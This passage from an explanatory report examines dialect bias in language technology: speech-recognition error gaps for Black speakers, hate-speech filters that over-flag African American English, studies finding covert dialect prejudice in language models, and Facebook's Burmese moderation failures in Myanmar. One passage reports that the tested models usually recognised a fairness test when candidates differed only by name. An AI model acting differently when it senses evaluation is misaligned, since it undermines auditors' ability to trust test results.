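| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 |
| Canary-Qwen | 2.5 billion | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 |
| Granite-Speech | 2 billion | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 |
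| Granite-Speech | 8 billion | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 |

Within each family, the bigger model made fewer mistakes for Black speakers. Whisper's gap almost disappeared, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. But all nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. Qwen3-1.7B, the most accurate model, made three times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

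A small gap in error rates between groups doesn't always mean that a system works well. A Black user would get fewer errors from Qwen3-1.7B than from Whisper-large-v3, even though Qwen's gap is far larger. Whisper's gap is small partly because it did strangely poorly on white speakers, whose error rate was almost three times that of Asian speakers reading the same sentences.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that adding a large language model does not amplify racial bias, but this depends on how one measures bias. They divide the error rate of the worst-served of the seven groups by that of the best-served, and this ratio is lower for a Granite model than for every Whisper model. The Black-white gap alone is smaller for Whisper-large-v3 than for any of the five systems that use a large language model.

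Larger models don't help with every accent. On Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 had a higher error rate than Whisper-small (19.0% versus 17.6%) because it kept inserting words that nobody had said. One transcript was just the phrase "the 1st day of the" repeated.

These numbers probably make the systems look better than they are. People reading prepared sentences don't use habitual "be" or leave out "is", so the test covers only pronunciation. The nine models are openly available and were popular in February 2026, and the big companies' private systems may do better.

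### What the errors do to people

Recognition errors mostly cause users extra effort and irritation, but some of the harm is worse. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth et al., 2021), a collaboration between Stanford linguistics and Google, found that the errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson who speak dialects that speech recognition tends to handle badly. When a system failed, 83% repeated themselves. In Atlanta, where most respondents were Black, 58% changed the way they spoke. One person on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Another, from Atlanta, wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

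Half of the 215 respondents said they stopped using the technology. Liang and Wassink take this to mean they gave it up completely, though some may have meant only that they stopped on that occasion. The survey had no comparison group of people with standard accents, who sometimes have to repeat themselves to their phones too. So it documents what these speakers go through but can't measure how much of it is due to dialect.

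Transcription errors can also harm people who never asked to be transcribed. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared machine and human transcripts of patients talking with nurses during home visits. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI note-taking in nursing, all four systems in the study did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones. The biggest differences were in the emotional and social aspects of language, which nurses use to judge how someone is coping. These patients are directly affected because the system processes their words, but they may not know it exists. If they never see the transcript, they can't correct it the way a user can repeat a misheard command.

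Koenecke and colleagues warned of similar problems if employers score job interviews automatically or courts rely on machine transcripts. That is plausible, but none of these studies traces a transcription error to a missed diagnosis, a lost job or a wrong verdict. The documented harm is that speech recognition works worse for some people, who then do extra work, feel bad about how they talk, or go without it.

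### What the companies knew

There is little public record of whom the five companies consulted before 2020, but there is better evidence about what they put in their training data, at least for Google. Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, examined the human-transcribed voice searches that Google used to train a recogniser. Only 5% came from southern states, and an automatic classifier labelled just 2% of those as African American English, which is one in every thousand recordings in the training set. A sociolinguist who saw that figure would have predicted that the recogniser would mishear speakers of African American English more often than others.

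So ignorance is a reasonable explanation for the early failures, as is thrift, since recording and transcribing more speakers costs money. Ignorance is no longer an excuse after March 2020, when Koenecke and colleagues published their results in a prominent journal and thanked the companies' speech teams for their help. IBM was one of the five companies, and its Granite models still had gaps of 3.4 and 4.5 points in the 2026 benchmark. By then, any company building a recogniser for Americans could have known about the problem and chosen how much to spend on it.

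Linguists are scarce even in research on this problem. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech recognition for African American English and similar varieties. They classed 31 as machine learning or NLP, 11 as human-computer interaction, and two as linguistics. This count misses some work that linguists published with computer scientists, but it fits the citation pattern in NLP as a whole.

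### When linguists and speakers took part

Garg and colleagues, including Zion Mengesha, a linguist who had also worked on the 2020 study, next did the closest thing to a rerun of the launch. They needed far more African American English speech than anyone had labelled, so they trained the classifier to identify it, using about 20 hours of sociolinguists' interviews along with clips from YouTube and a public speech collection. They then ran the classifier on untranscribed voice searches and found about 8.4 million likely examples. They used a larger model to transcribe these and trained their recogniser further on the results.

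The error rate on African American English fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate on mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%. Errors had been 25% more frequent on African American English than on mainstream speech, and were now 15.4% more frequent. The drop for African American English amounts to one fewer error in every 200 words.

About 3 million clips from southern regions where the dialect is common lowered the error rate to 6.1%, while 5.5 million from the largest cities lowered it to 6.3%, so choosing clips by region helped. The full set did slightly better than either, so the amount of data also mattered.

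The main weakness is that the same classifier chose the test recordings. If it missed some kinds of African American English, the training data and the test would both lack them, and the improvement would look more general than it was. Li and colleagues found this kind of problem, in which a system improves on one set of recordings without getting better at the dialect. When they trained Whisper further on the sociolinguistic interviews, its average error rate on that collection fell from 34% to 27%, but its error rate on the Princeville documentary rose from 29% to 82%.

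A broader collection of speech is therefore valuable, and speakers of the dialect have helped make one. In September 2023, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, announced Project Elevate Black Voices. According to Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, the aim was a high-quality dataset that Howard could share with people working on speech technology, under rules meant to ensure that Black communities benefit. Howard University reports that the researchers collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states.

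The university also says that existing speech data contains little natural African American English. Liang and Wassink's survey suggests one reason. If people change how they speak in order to be understood, the companies' logs fill up with that altered speech, and a model trained on them gets no better at recognizing how people talk at home. Recording people in ordinary conversation could fix this.

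At first, only researchers at historically Black colleges and universities could use the dataset outside Google, whose developers were to use it to improve the company's products, according to JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition*. Hill (2026), in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*, still described the work on Google's products as in progress in October 2026. A better dataset does not guarantee a better product, so the evidence to look for is Google's error rates for Black speakers before and after training on the new recordings, measured on people who were neither in the dataset nor selected by a classifier.

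## Hate-speech filters and chatbots that judge people by dialect

Speech recognition software sometimes transcribes African American English incorrectly, but even software that starts with the right written words can be wrong about what they mean or what sort of person wrote them.

### How a filter learns what is offensive

Social media companies use filters because people post far more than moderators can read. To build a filter, developers collect a sample of posts and pay annotators to label each one, for example as "offensive" or "harmless". They train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into these categories, by adjusting it until its output matches the annotators' labels as often as possible. The classifier has no other information about what is offensive, so if the annotators misunderstand a dialect, it learns to repeat their mistakes.

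Among speakers of African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". The linguist Arthur Spears described such harmless uses in 1998. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the dialect sentence scored 95% and the standard one 6% on Perspective, a public tool for rating toxicity from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. Crowd workers supplied the labels behind Perspective, and they saw each text without any information about its author.

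Sap and colleagues then examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train filters. The makers of the first, from 2017, found about 25,000 tweets by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech. The second, from 2018, has about 100,000. To estimate each tweet's dialect, Sap and colleagues used software that had learned which words are typical of places with many Black or white residents. They trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, the tweets it wrongly flagged:

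| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 collection | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018 collection | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

"Wrongly" here means that the classifier disagreed with the annotators. If an annotator mistakenly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier's label counted as correct. The table therefore shows only the errors that the classifiers added to the annotators' own.

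A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem and concluded that the filter worked better for Black users. The 2017 classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Annotators had labelled more than three quarters of that collection "offensive", and tweets in African American English were especially likely to have the label, so a classifier could score well on those tweets by flagging nearly all of them.

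*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier may learn a false link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels. Collecting tweets by searching for listed words probably makes this worse, because it brings in dialect tweets that contain those words and leaves out most ordinary dialect tweets.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections. On average, the 2017 classifier gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among users who had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. The second comparison better reflects the effect on Black users in general, because many of them don't tweet in the dialect. For both comparisons, Sap and colleagues assume that the groups' tweets are equally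 offensive on average, an assumption they state but did not test.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested. Thomas Davidson, a sociologist, had led the team that made the 2017 collection. Having a social scientist on the team didn't prevent the problem, although he later helped expose it.

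Both studies tested a kind of research classifier that large language models have since largely replaced, so their percentages don't describe today's filters. Neither study counted posts that a real platform had removed.

### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

If the annotators' ignorance was part of the problem, telling them about the dialect should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this on 1,351 tweets, with five annotators per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to think directly about the author's likely race.

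Annotators who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. With the dialect information, this fell to 33.1%, and with the prompt about race to 30.1%. When annotators were asked whether the tweets offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

So a sentence or two of background changed many labels, but it's less clear that the new labels were more accurate. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. No panel of dialect speakers supplied correct answers for comparison. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that information about the author can also reinforce an annotator's biases. Sap and colleagues did not train a filter on the new labels, so the experiment does not show how they would affect one.

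Some annotators' labels reflect their beliefs more than any lack of information. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) used questionnaires from social psychology to measure annotators' racist beliefs and other attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, reports that people who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. On anti-Black language, Perspective's scores matched these annotators' ratings more closely than other annotators' ratings. Explaining the dialect to these annotators would probably do little to change their labels, but a developer could choose annotators differently.

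### The same speaker in two voices

Hate-speech filters classify posts, but people also judge the writer by dialect. Asking people about this directly doesn't work well, because many won't admit to looking down on a dialect or don't know that they do.

In 1960 the social psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues published a way around this, now called the matched-guise technique. A person fluent in two languages or dialects records the same passage in each. Listeners hear the recordings mixed with others, believe every voice belongs to a different person, and rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence or honesty. Since the speaker and the message are the same, a difference in the ratings must come from the language variety.

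Researchers soon applied the technique to American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reviews this work, citing a 1969 study in which Lambert and G. Richard Tucker tested white and Black listeners' reactions to several dialects. It also describes a 1999 field version, in which one man phoned the same landlords in standard English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, he got far fewer appointments when he used either of the last two.

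### From listeners to language models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, replaced the listeners with language models. The team included Sharese King, a linguist who had studied how people judge a Black speaker's alibi in different dialects. Their method, matched guise probing, works like this:

1. Take a text in African American English and a version with the same meaning in standard English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". There were 2,019 such pairs of tweets, and the team also tested unpaired tweets, which are closer to what people really write.
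2. Put each text into a sentence for the model to continue, such as "a person who says … tends to be". The sentence never mentions race.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".
4. Compare the two probabilities and average over all the pairs:

association = average of log(probability after dialect text ÷ probability after standard text)

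If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect text and 0.1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.69. A positive score means the word is more likely after the dialect text, a negative score means it is more likely after the standard English text, and zero means dialect makes no difference.

The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The traits came from a series of studies, beginning at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans picked adjectives to describe ethnic groups. The adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that the models were not just reacting to any departure from standard English.

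Hofmann and colleagues describe these stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. That comparison is uneven because the people in the Princeton studies knew they were describing African Americans and could hold back, while the models were given only dialect. A fairer comparison would use people's ratings in matched-guise experiments.

The team then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association was −0.046, which means that dialect lowered a job's probability by roughly 5%. The jobs least associated with the dialect, such as professor and economist, mostly required a degree, while those most associated with it included cook and guard. Across the models, jobs more strongly associated with the dialect had less prestige, but the evidence for this comes from the older ones. In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about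 people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the link is not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and the team could not run the analysis on GPT-4.

For the court decisions, a model had to choose between two outcomes, and the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement:

| Outcome | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
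| Death sentence, not life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points are large enough to matter in a real court, although a real court would not decide a murder case based on a tweet.

### Why tests that name a group missed it

Developers had usually tested their models for racism by naming a group. When Hofmann and colleagues used the words "Black" and "white" in place of the dialect texts, GPT-4's top adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers call prejudice against a named group "overt" and prejudice that appears only in response to dialect "covert".

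Training on human feedback may explain part of the difference. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce the kind those people prefer. An annotator can easily see that an insult to Black people is racist. It's much harder to object to a poor rating of a writer whose race isn't mentioned, because the bias shows only when that rating is compared with the one for the same message in standard English. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

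The researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. The overt score measured how much more strongly a model associated Black people with the 1933 stereotypes than with other adjectives, and the covert score measured the same for the dialect. The overt score fell from 0.135 to −0.119, while the covert score rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a change small enough to be due to chance. So the gap between overt and covert prejudice grew because overt prejudice fell, and the comparison doesn't show that feedback made covert prejudice worse. It also covers only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

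Larger models predicted text in African American English better but had stronger covert stereotypes. A model can therefore get better at processing a dialect without treating its speakers any better, so the progress in speech recognition may not carry over to these models.

### Newer models and other dialects

Later studies mostly find bias in the same direction, but their results differ on its size and on what happens when a prompt names the dialect.

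Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Most differences in ratings were small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time. The differences mostly grew when the models saw both tweets in a pair together, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by about half. This could matter in hiring, where employers rank applicants against each other. But the models were rating the tweets, not the people who wrote them, and some of the largest gaps were in "articulation" and "unsophistication". A casual tweet may score lower on sophistication than a tidied-up translation without any prejudice about its author.

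The effects were also small when Abdullah and Orji tested ten openly available models on descriptions of tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average. To see how much of this was noise, they replaced the dialect texts with trivial facts, such as whether the person liked red or blue. The differences from dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the differences from the trivial facts. African American English also made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely for a roommate, which no single stereotype would explain. Abdullah and Orji put more weight on the pattern of the effects than on their size, because the negative associations appeared in most of the models and each dialect had its own set.

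*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer result from ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. Given a writer of standard German and a writer of dialect, the models tended to link the dialect writer with words such as "uneducated" and assign that writer the job requiring less education, for example farmworker instead of psychiatrist. Naming the dialect made the bias stronger, which seems to contradict the finding that models behave well when a prompt names a group.

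The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and Bui and colleagues named a dialect. Feedback training may have made models careful about the word "Black" but not about "Bavarian". The test format also matters. When Kondapally and colleagues showed models one tweet at a time, naming the dialect reduced bias in two of their three models. The clearest increases in bias came in side-by-side comparisons, which Bui and colleagues also used.

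In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave similar tests to people and to language models. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that grew up in cities with many migrants and borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. The researchers gave 83 Dutch speakers an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and names when two categories share a key. People were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names like Mohamed than with names like Thomas. Their average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, where zero means no association.

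Reaction times make no sense for a language model, so the seven models assigned each word to one of two names instead. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. The human and model scores are similar in direction, but they come from different tasks, so we can't use them to tell who is more biased. The association also isn't necessarily a prejudice, since Straattaal arose among migrants and their neighbours. The separate rating task is better evidence of disapproval. People rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch on a 100-point scale, and most models gave broadly similar patterns of answers.

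Oldenhof and colleagues also question whether terms from human psychology fit language models. A person's implicit attitude comes from automatic mental processing, but in research on models "implicit" usually means only that the researcher asked indirectly. The same caution applies to "covert" prejudice, which is a pattern in a model's output and need not involve a hidden opinion.

### What the outputs say about real decisions

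These studies show that changing the dialect of a text can change what a model predicts about its writer, but not that an employer rejected anyone or a court sentenced anyone because of such a prediction. Abdullah and Orji say that their probabilities alone don't establish that kind of harm. Most résumés are in standard English, so dialect is more likely to affect a hiring system that reads social media posts, chat messages or interview transcripts.

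The most careful recent test of decisions used names instead of dialect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical triage, varying the applicants' names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a gap that remained significant after statistical correction. The models usually recognised a fairness test when all the candidates in a ranking were identical except for their names, but the hiring result was similar when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

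This result is encouraging for names, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that it may not hold for dialect. The obvious next experiment would keep their design and give each applicant a cover letter in one of two dialects. It would also need to test current models, since the newest ones in the dialect studies date from late 2025.

### What earlier consultation could have changed

Hate-speech filters directly affect the people whose posts they misclassify and indirectly affect readers who never see those posts. Covert prejudice in language models puts applicants and defendants at risk when someone else gives their words to a model, and they may never learn that this happened. The evidence that filters make errors is strong, but the harm from covert prejudice is still hypothetical.

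In both cases, the relevant knowledge already existed. Spears had written about harmless uses of words that seem offensive nearly 20 years before the 2017 collection, and Lambert had tested reactions to American dialects 50 years before GPT-2. There is little public evidence about whom the companies consulted. But Perspective's annotators had no information about who wrote the text they rated, and the tests that developers published for their models measured overt racism, so whoever the companies consulted, this knowledge did not shape either process.

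For filters, drawing on other disciplines would probably have reduced the errors without removing them, since some came from how developers collected the tweets and some from annotators' own prejudice. For language models, researchers found the problem with a technique from social psychology. A developer could have run the same test before release with a few thousand paired sentences, but it would not have shown how to fix the problem. "We don't have a solution yet," King told UChicago News, in *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*.

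Kondapally and colleagues have since tried training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for six of the 12 traits when the model scored one tweet at a time, but widened it for eight in side-by-side comparisons. Until a better method is found, developers could best use early test results to warn customers against ranking people by their writing with the model.

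## Facebook's language systems in Myanmar

For years, Facebook's moderation in Myanmar failed to remove posts that called for killing a minority, the opposite fault to that of filters that flag too much African American English. The people most at risk had usually written none of these posts, and some may never have used Facebook.

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), an investigation of how the company moderated posts in Burmese. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies the following year, and the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2. Phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used no other site. Facebook had 7.3 million active users in the country in 2015 and about 18 million by mid-2018, a third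 of the population.

### Five years of warnings

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, a largely Buddhist country. Fighting in the state in 2012 killed scores of people and displaced 140,000, and threats against Muslims appeared on Facebook. One nationalist group called its page the "Kalar Beheading Gang". "Kalar" is a word for people of South Asian descent that many Burmese speakers use as a slur, especially against Muslims.

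Activists and researchers began warning the company that year. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) lists most of these contacts from the activists' perspective, and Reuters saw emails and messages that support parts of its account.

| Date | Who warned Facebook | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung of MIDO, a local digital rights group, at two conferences | No reply to follow-up emails |
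| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a film-maker studying at Stanford, at headquarters | An introduction to a team that worked on bullying |
| March to December 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher, and local activists, in calls and messages | A reporting tool in Burmese |
| March and May 2015 | Schissler, then the technology entrepreneur David Madden, in talks at headquarters | Community rules in Burmese that September, and awareness campaigns |
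| 9 September 2017 | Victoire Rio of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, by email | Hardly any reply |

In July 2014, a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The government briefly blocked Facebook. At one point a Facebook employee asked Schissler whether a genocide against the Rohingya was possible, and he warned that it was.

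In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked security posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson. More than 723,000 Rohingya fled, according to UN figures in Fortune (2018), which also gives a conservative estimate of 10,000 dead.

A year later, the UN's fact-finding mission called for the investigation and prosecution of Myanmar's top generals for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", a phrase quoted in The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report*. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It recommended a thorough, independent examination of how much violence the posts had caused, which it did not claim to know.

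### Two ways to store the same word

Computers store text as numbers called code points, roughly one for each letter or sign. Unicode, the international standard, has included the Burmese script since 1999. Most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi instead, a font that reuses Unicode's numbers for different signs. In *Fixing Burmese* (2018), the Google engineers Carr, Hoffman and Swartz sorted Burmese searches from mid-2017 and found that 78.7% were clearly in Zawgyi and 0.9% clearly in Unicode. The rest could have been either.

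The word "Myanmar" looks the same to a reader in both systems, provided the phone has the right font. These are the code points behind it:

| System | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019 | 103C | 1014 | 103A | 1019 | 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B | 1019 | 1014 | 1039 | 1019 | 102C |

Unicode and Zawgyi both encode the letter "m" as 1019. On the screen, the sign for "r" wraps around the first "m". Unicode stores this sign after the letter, as 103C, while Zawgyi stores it before the letter, as 103B, which is a different sign in Unicode. The two systems also use different numbers for the mark that closes the first syllable.

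Suppose the six-number word above were a slur, and developers trained a hate-speech classifier only on Unicode posts. The classifier would learn the first row of the table, but it wouldn't recognize the second row when someone posted the slur from a Zawgyi phone. A list of banned words would fail in the same way.

Adding Zawgyi posts to the training data helps, but doesn't solve everything. The Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* explains that fonts of this kind can have up to eight code points for parts of that one "r" sign, and that people can type a vowel before or after its consonant. Two Zawgyi users can therefore store the same word differently. The text also has no label showing which system it uses, so software has to guess. One clue is that a Unicode word can't begin with 103B, because that sign has to follow a consonant. Carr and his colleagues trained a model to use clues like this,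 based on how often one code point follows another, and released it free with a converter.

Facebook engineers LaGrow and Pruzan (2019) write in *Integrating autoconversion* that the company adopted the tool around September 2018. From then on, Facebook converted all text to Unicode before passing it to the classifiers.

The Zawgyi encoding was a real obstacle, but it is a poor excuse for what happened in 2017. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, Facebook had no Burmese classifiers at the time, so there were none for the encoding to interfere with. Zawgyi was also so dominant that a classifier trained only on Zawgyi posts could probably have caught a fair number of harmful posts.

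### Lentils and camels

In 2017, Facebook tried using a list of slurs. It began removing posts that contained "kalar" and suspending the people who wrote them. But the word is also part of ordinary phrases, according to WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. "Kalar pae" means lentils, and a hot chili has a similar name. Angry users blamed the local volunteers who had been helping Facebook find dangerous posts.

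The list could also miss abuse. The Burmese for "camel" is "kalar aot", so people mocked the Rohingya with cartoons of camels, which a program that searches for written words can't detect. Any Burmese speaker could have told the company that "kalar" also appears in a word for lentils. Detecting automatically whether "kalar" is an insult is harder, because the program has to take account of the words around it, and usually of who is talking about whom.

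### Two mistranslations

Facebook also offered to translate Burmese posts into English. In August 2017 someone wrote, "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", and added that none should be left alive. A year later, Reuters found that Facebook translated the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so this error doesn't prove that the detection system failed on the same post. But it shows how little an English speaker could learn about Burmese Facebook from the company's own tools. Facebook removed the feature after the investigation came out.

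In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported a mistranslation whose effect was much easier to trace. A Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank had posted a photo of himself leaning on a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption. They questioned him for several hours and released him once they realised the mistake. Facebook apologised for the mistranslation.

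This impact was direct. Police held someone for a few hours because an officer believed a wrong translation. The harm in Myanmar was far greater but much harder to attribute to software, because no one can point to a single output that led soldiers to burn a Rohingya family's village.

In both cases the translation was fluent and came with no sign that it might be wrong. Hovy and Spruit ask whether a false answer would be worse than none. It clearly would be when the reader is a police officer looking for attackers. Facebook eventually switched the feature off for Burmese.

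### The people who read the reports

Without classifiers, Facebook depended on users to report hate speech and on staff to read it. Until late 2014, people in Myanmar had to use English forms to report it. The company had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and two in early 2015. Other reviewers, in Manila, spoke English. One of them recalled telling the company "I don't know the language" when a Burmese post came up.

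The later numbers come from Reuters and from the Frontier Myanmar journalists Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, in *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*:

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | about 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | about 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | about 202,000 |

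Rio put Facebook's global average at one reviewer for every 115,000 users, so even after the hiring, Myanmar had fewer reviewers per user than average, despite the recent mass killings there.

The translated reporting tool therefore let people send reports that hardly anyone could read. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, the system often closed unread reports with a notice that the post didn't break the rules. Users had no way of knowing that nobody had read their reports, and many gave up reporting.

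Language problems continued after the hiring. In April 2021, a Facebook user wrote in Burmese about cutting off money to the army, which had seized power that February. Facebook removed the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, found that the user was insulting the Chinese state, not Chinese people, and that the post wasn't hate speech. Burmese uses the same word for a state and its people. The Board also asked Facebook to provide its internal rules in the language that reviewers work in, which suggests that Burmese reviewers had been applying rules written in another language.

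### What 63% means

Facebook's main evidence of improvement in Myanmar was that it found a growing share of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. This share rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, according to *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* by Warofka (2018), who managed product policy at the company. Facebook acted on about 64,000 items in the third quarter, so its own systems and staff found roughly 40,000 of them first.

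That is a real change for a company that had left nearly all the searching to volunteers. But the percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on. If Facebook removed 100 of 1,000 hateful posts and had found 63 of those 100 itself, it would score 63% with 900 posts still up. In early August 2018, during the quarter with the highest percentage, Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims still online, some of them six years old.

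The percentage also doesn't measure how long a post stayed up, how many people saw it, or how many harmless posts were removed. A system that deletes almost anything containing a suspicious word or face can therefore score very well. Rio saw a "visible increase in moderation errors" in the same quarter. In October, Facebook blocked a news agency's page for almost ten hours after the agency posted photos of a nationalist monk's rally.

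Facebook also commissioned an assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people there for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR concluded, in Warofka's summary, that before 2018 Facebook wasn't doing enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. It recommended a human rights policy, a team that understood the country, more investment in automatic detection, support for the move to Unicode, and research into how hate speech spreads.

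Facebook paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. More importantly, BSR did not judge whether Facebook's policies and processes worked, which it put outside the project's scope. The assessment is therefore good evidence that the company had fallen short, but it does not show whether the fixes worked.

Myanmar began moving to Unicode in October 2019, after the government told phone companies and publishers to prepare (Global Voices, *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate*, 2019). Facebook converted posts between the two systems in the meantime. It has since stopped doing so, according to a July 2025 post by the petition organiser Saw Aung Myin.

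### How much the language systems explain

The army used soldiers and arson to drive the Rohingya out, and it could have done so without Facebook. It also ran a propaganda campaign on the site that involved several hundred soldiers over a number of years, the *New York Times* reported in 2018. That December, Facebook removed 425 Pages that posed as independent sources of news, entertainment and beauty tips, but that it had linked to the military or to earlier military Pages. Hate-speech filters check posts one at a time, and a beauty page secretly run by soldiers may contain no hate speech until they decide to post some. Finding such a page requires investigating who controls the account.

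Facebook's ranking system then helped such material spread. It favoured posts that provoked reactions, which required no understanding of Burmese. In 2014, activists made stickers for people to post under hateful messages in protest. The ranking system gave stickers a lot of weight, so each sticker pushed the hateful message to more people. Better linguistics wouldn't have prevented this, although an accurate Burmese classifier could have identified posts that the ranking system shouldn't promote.

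Understaffing best explains why hateful posts stayed up after people had reported them, and Facebook could have afforded more reviewers. Reuters found that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. A hundred of them would have earned at most $1.2 million a year in total, which Facebook made in profit about every 40 minutes in 2017. The contractor's fees would have added to this, but not enough to matter to a company with an annual profit of $15.9 billion.

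Of the failures involving language, the shortage of people who could read Burmese did the most damage. The well-known encoding and translation failures mattered less. The Zawgyi encoding made automatic detection harder, but Facebook hardly attempted it in Burmese until 2018. Nobody has shown that a reviewer relied on the "rainbow" mistranslation.

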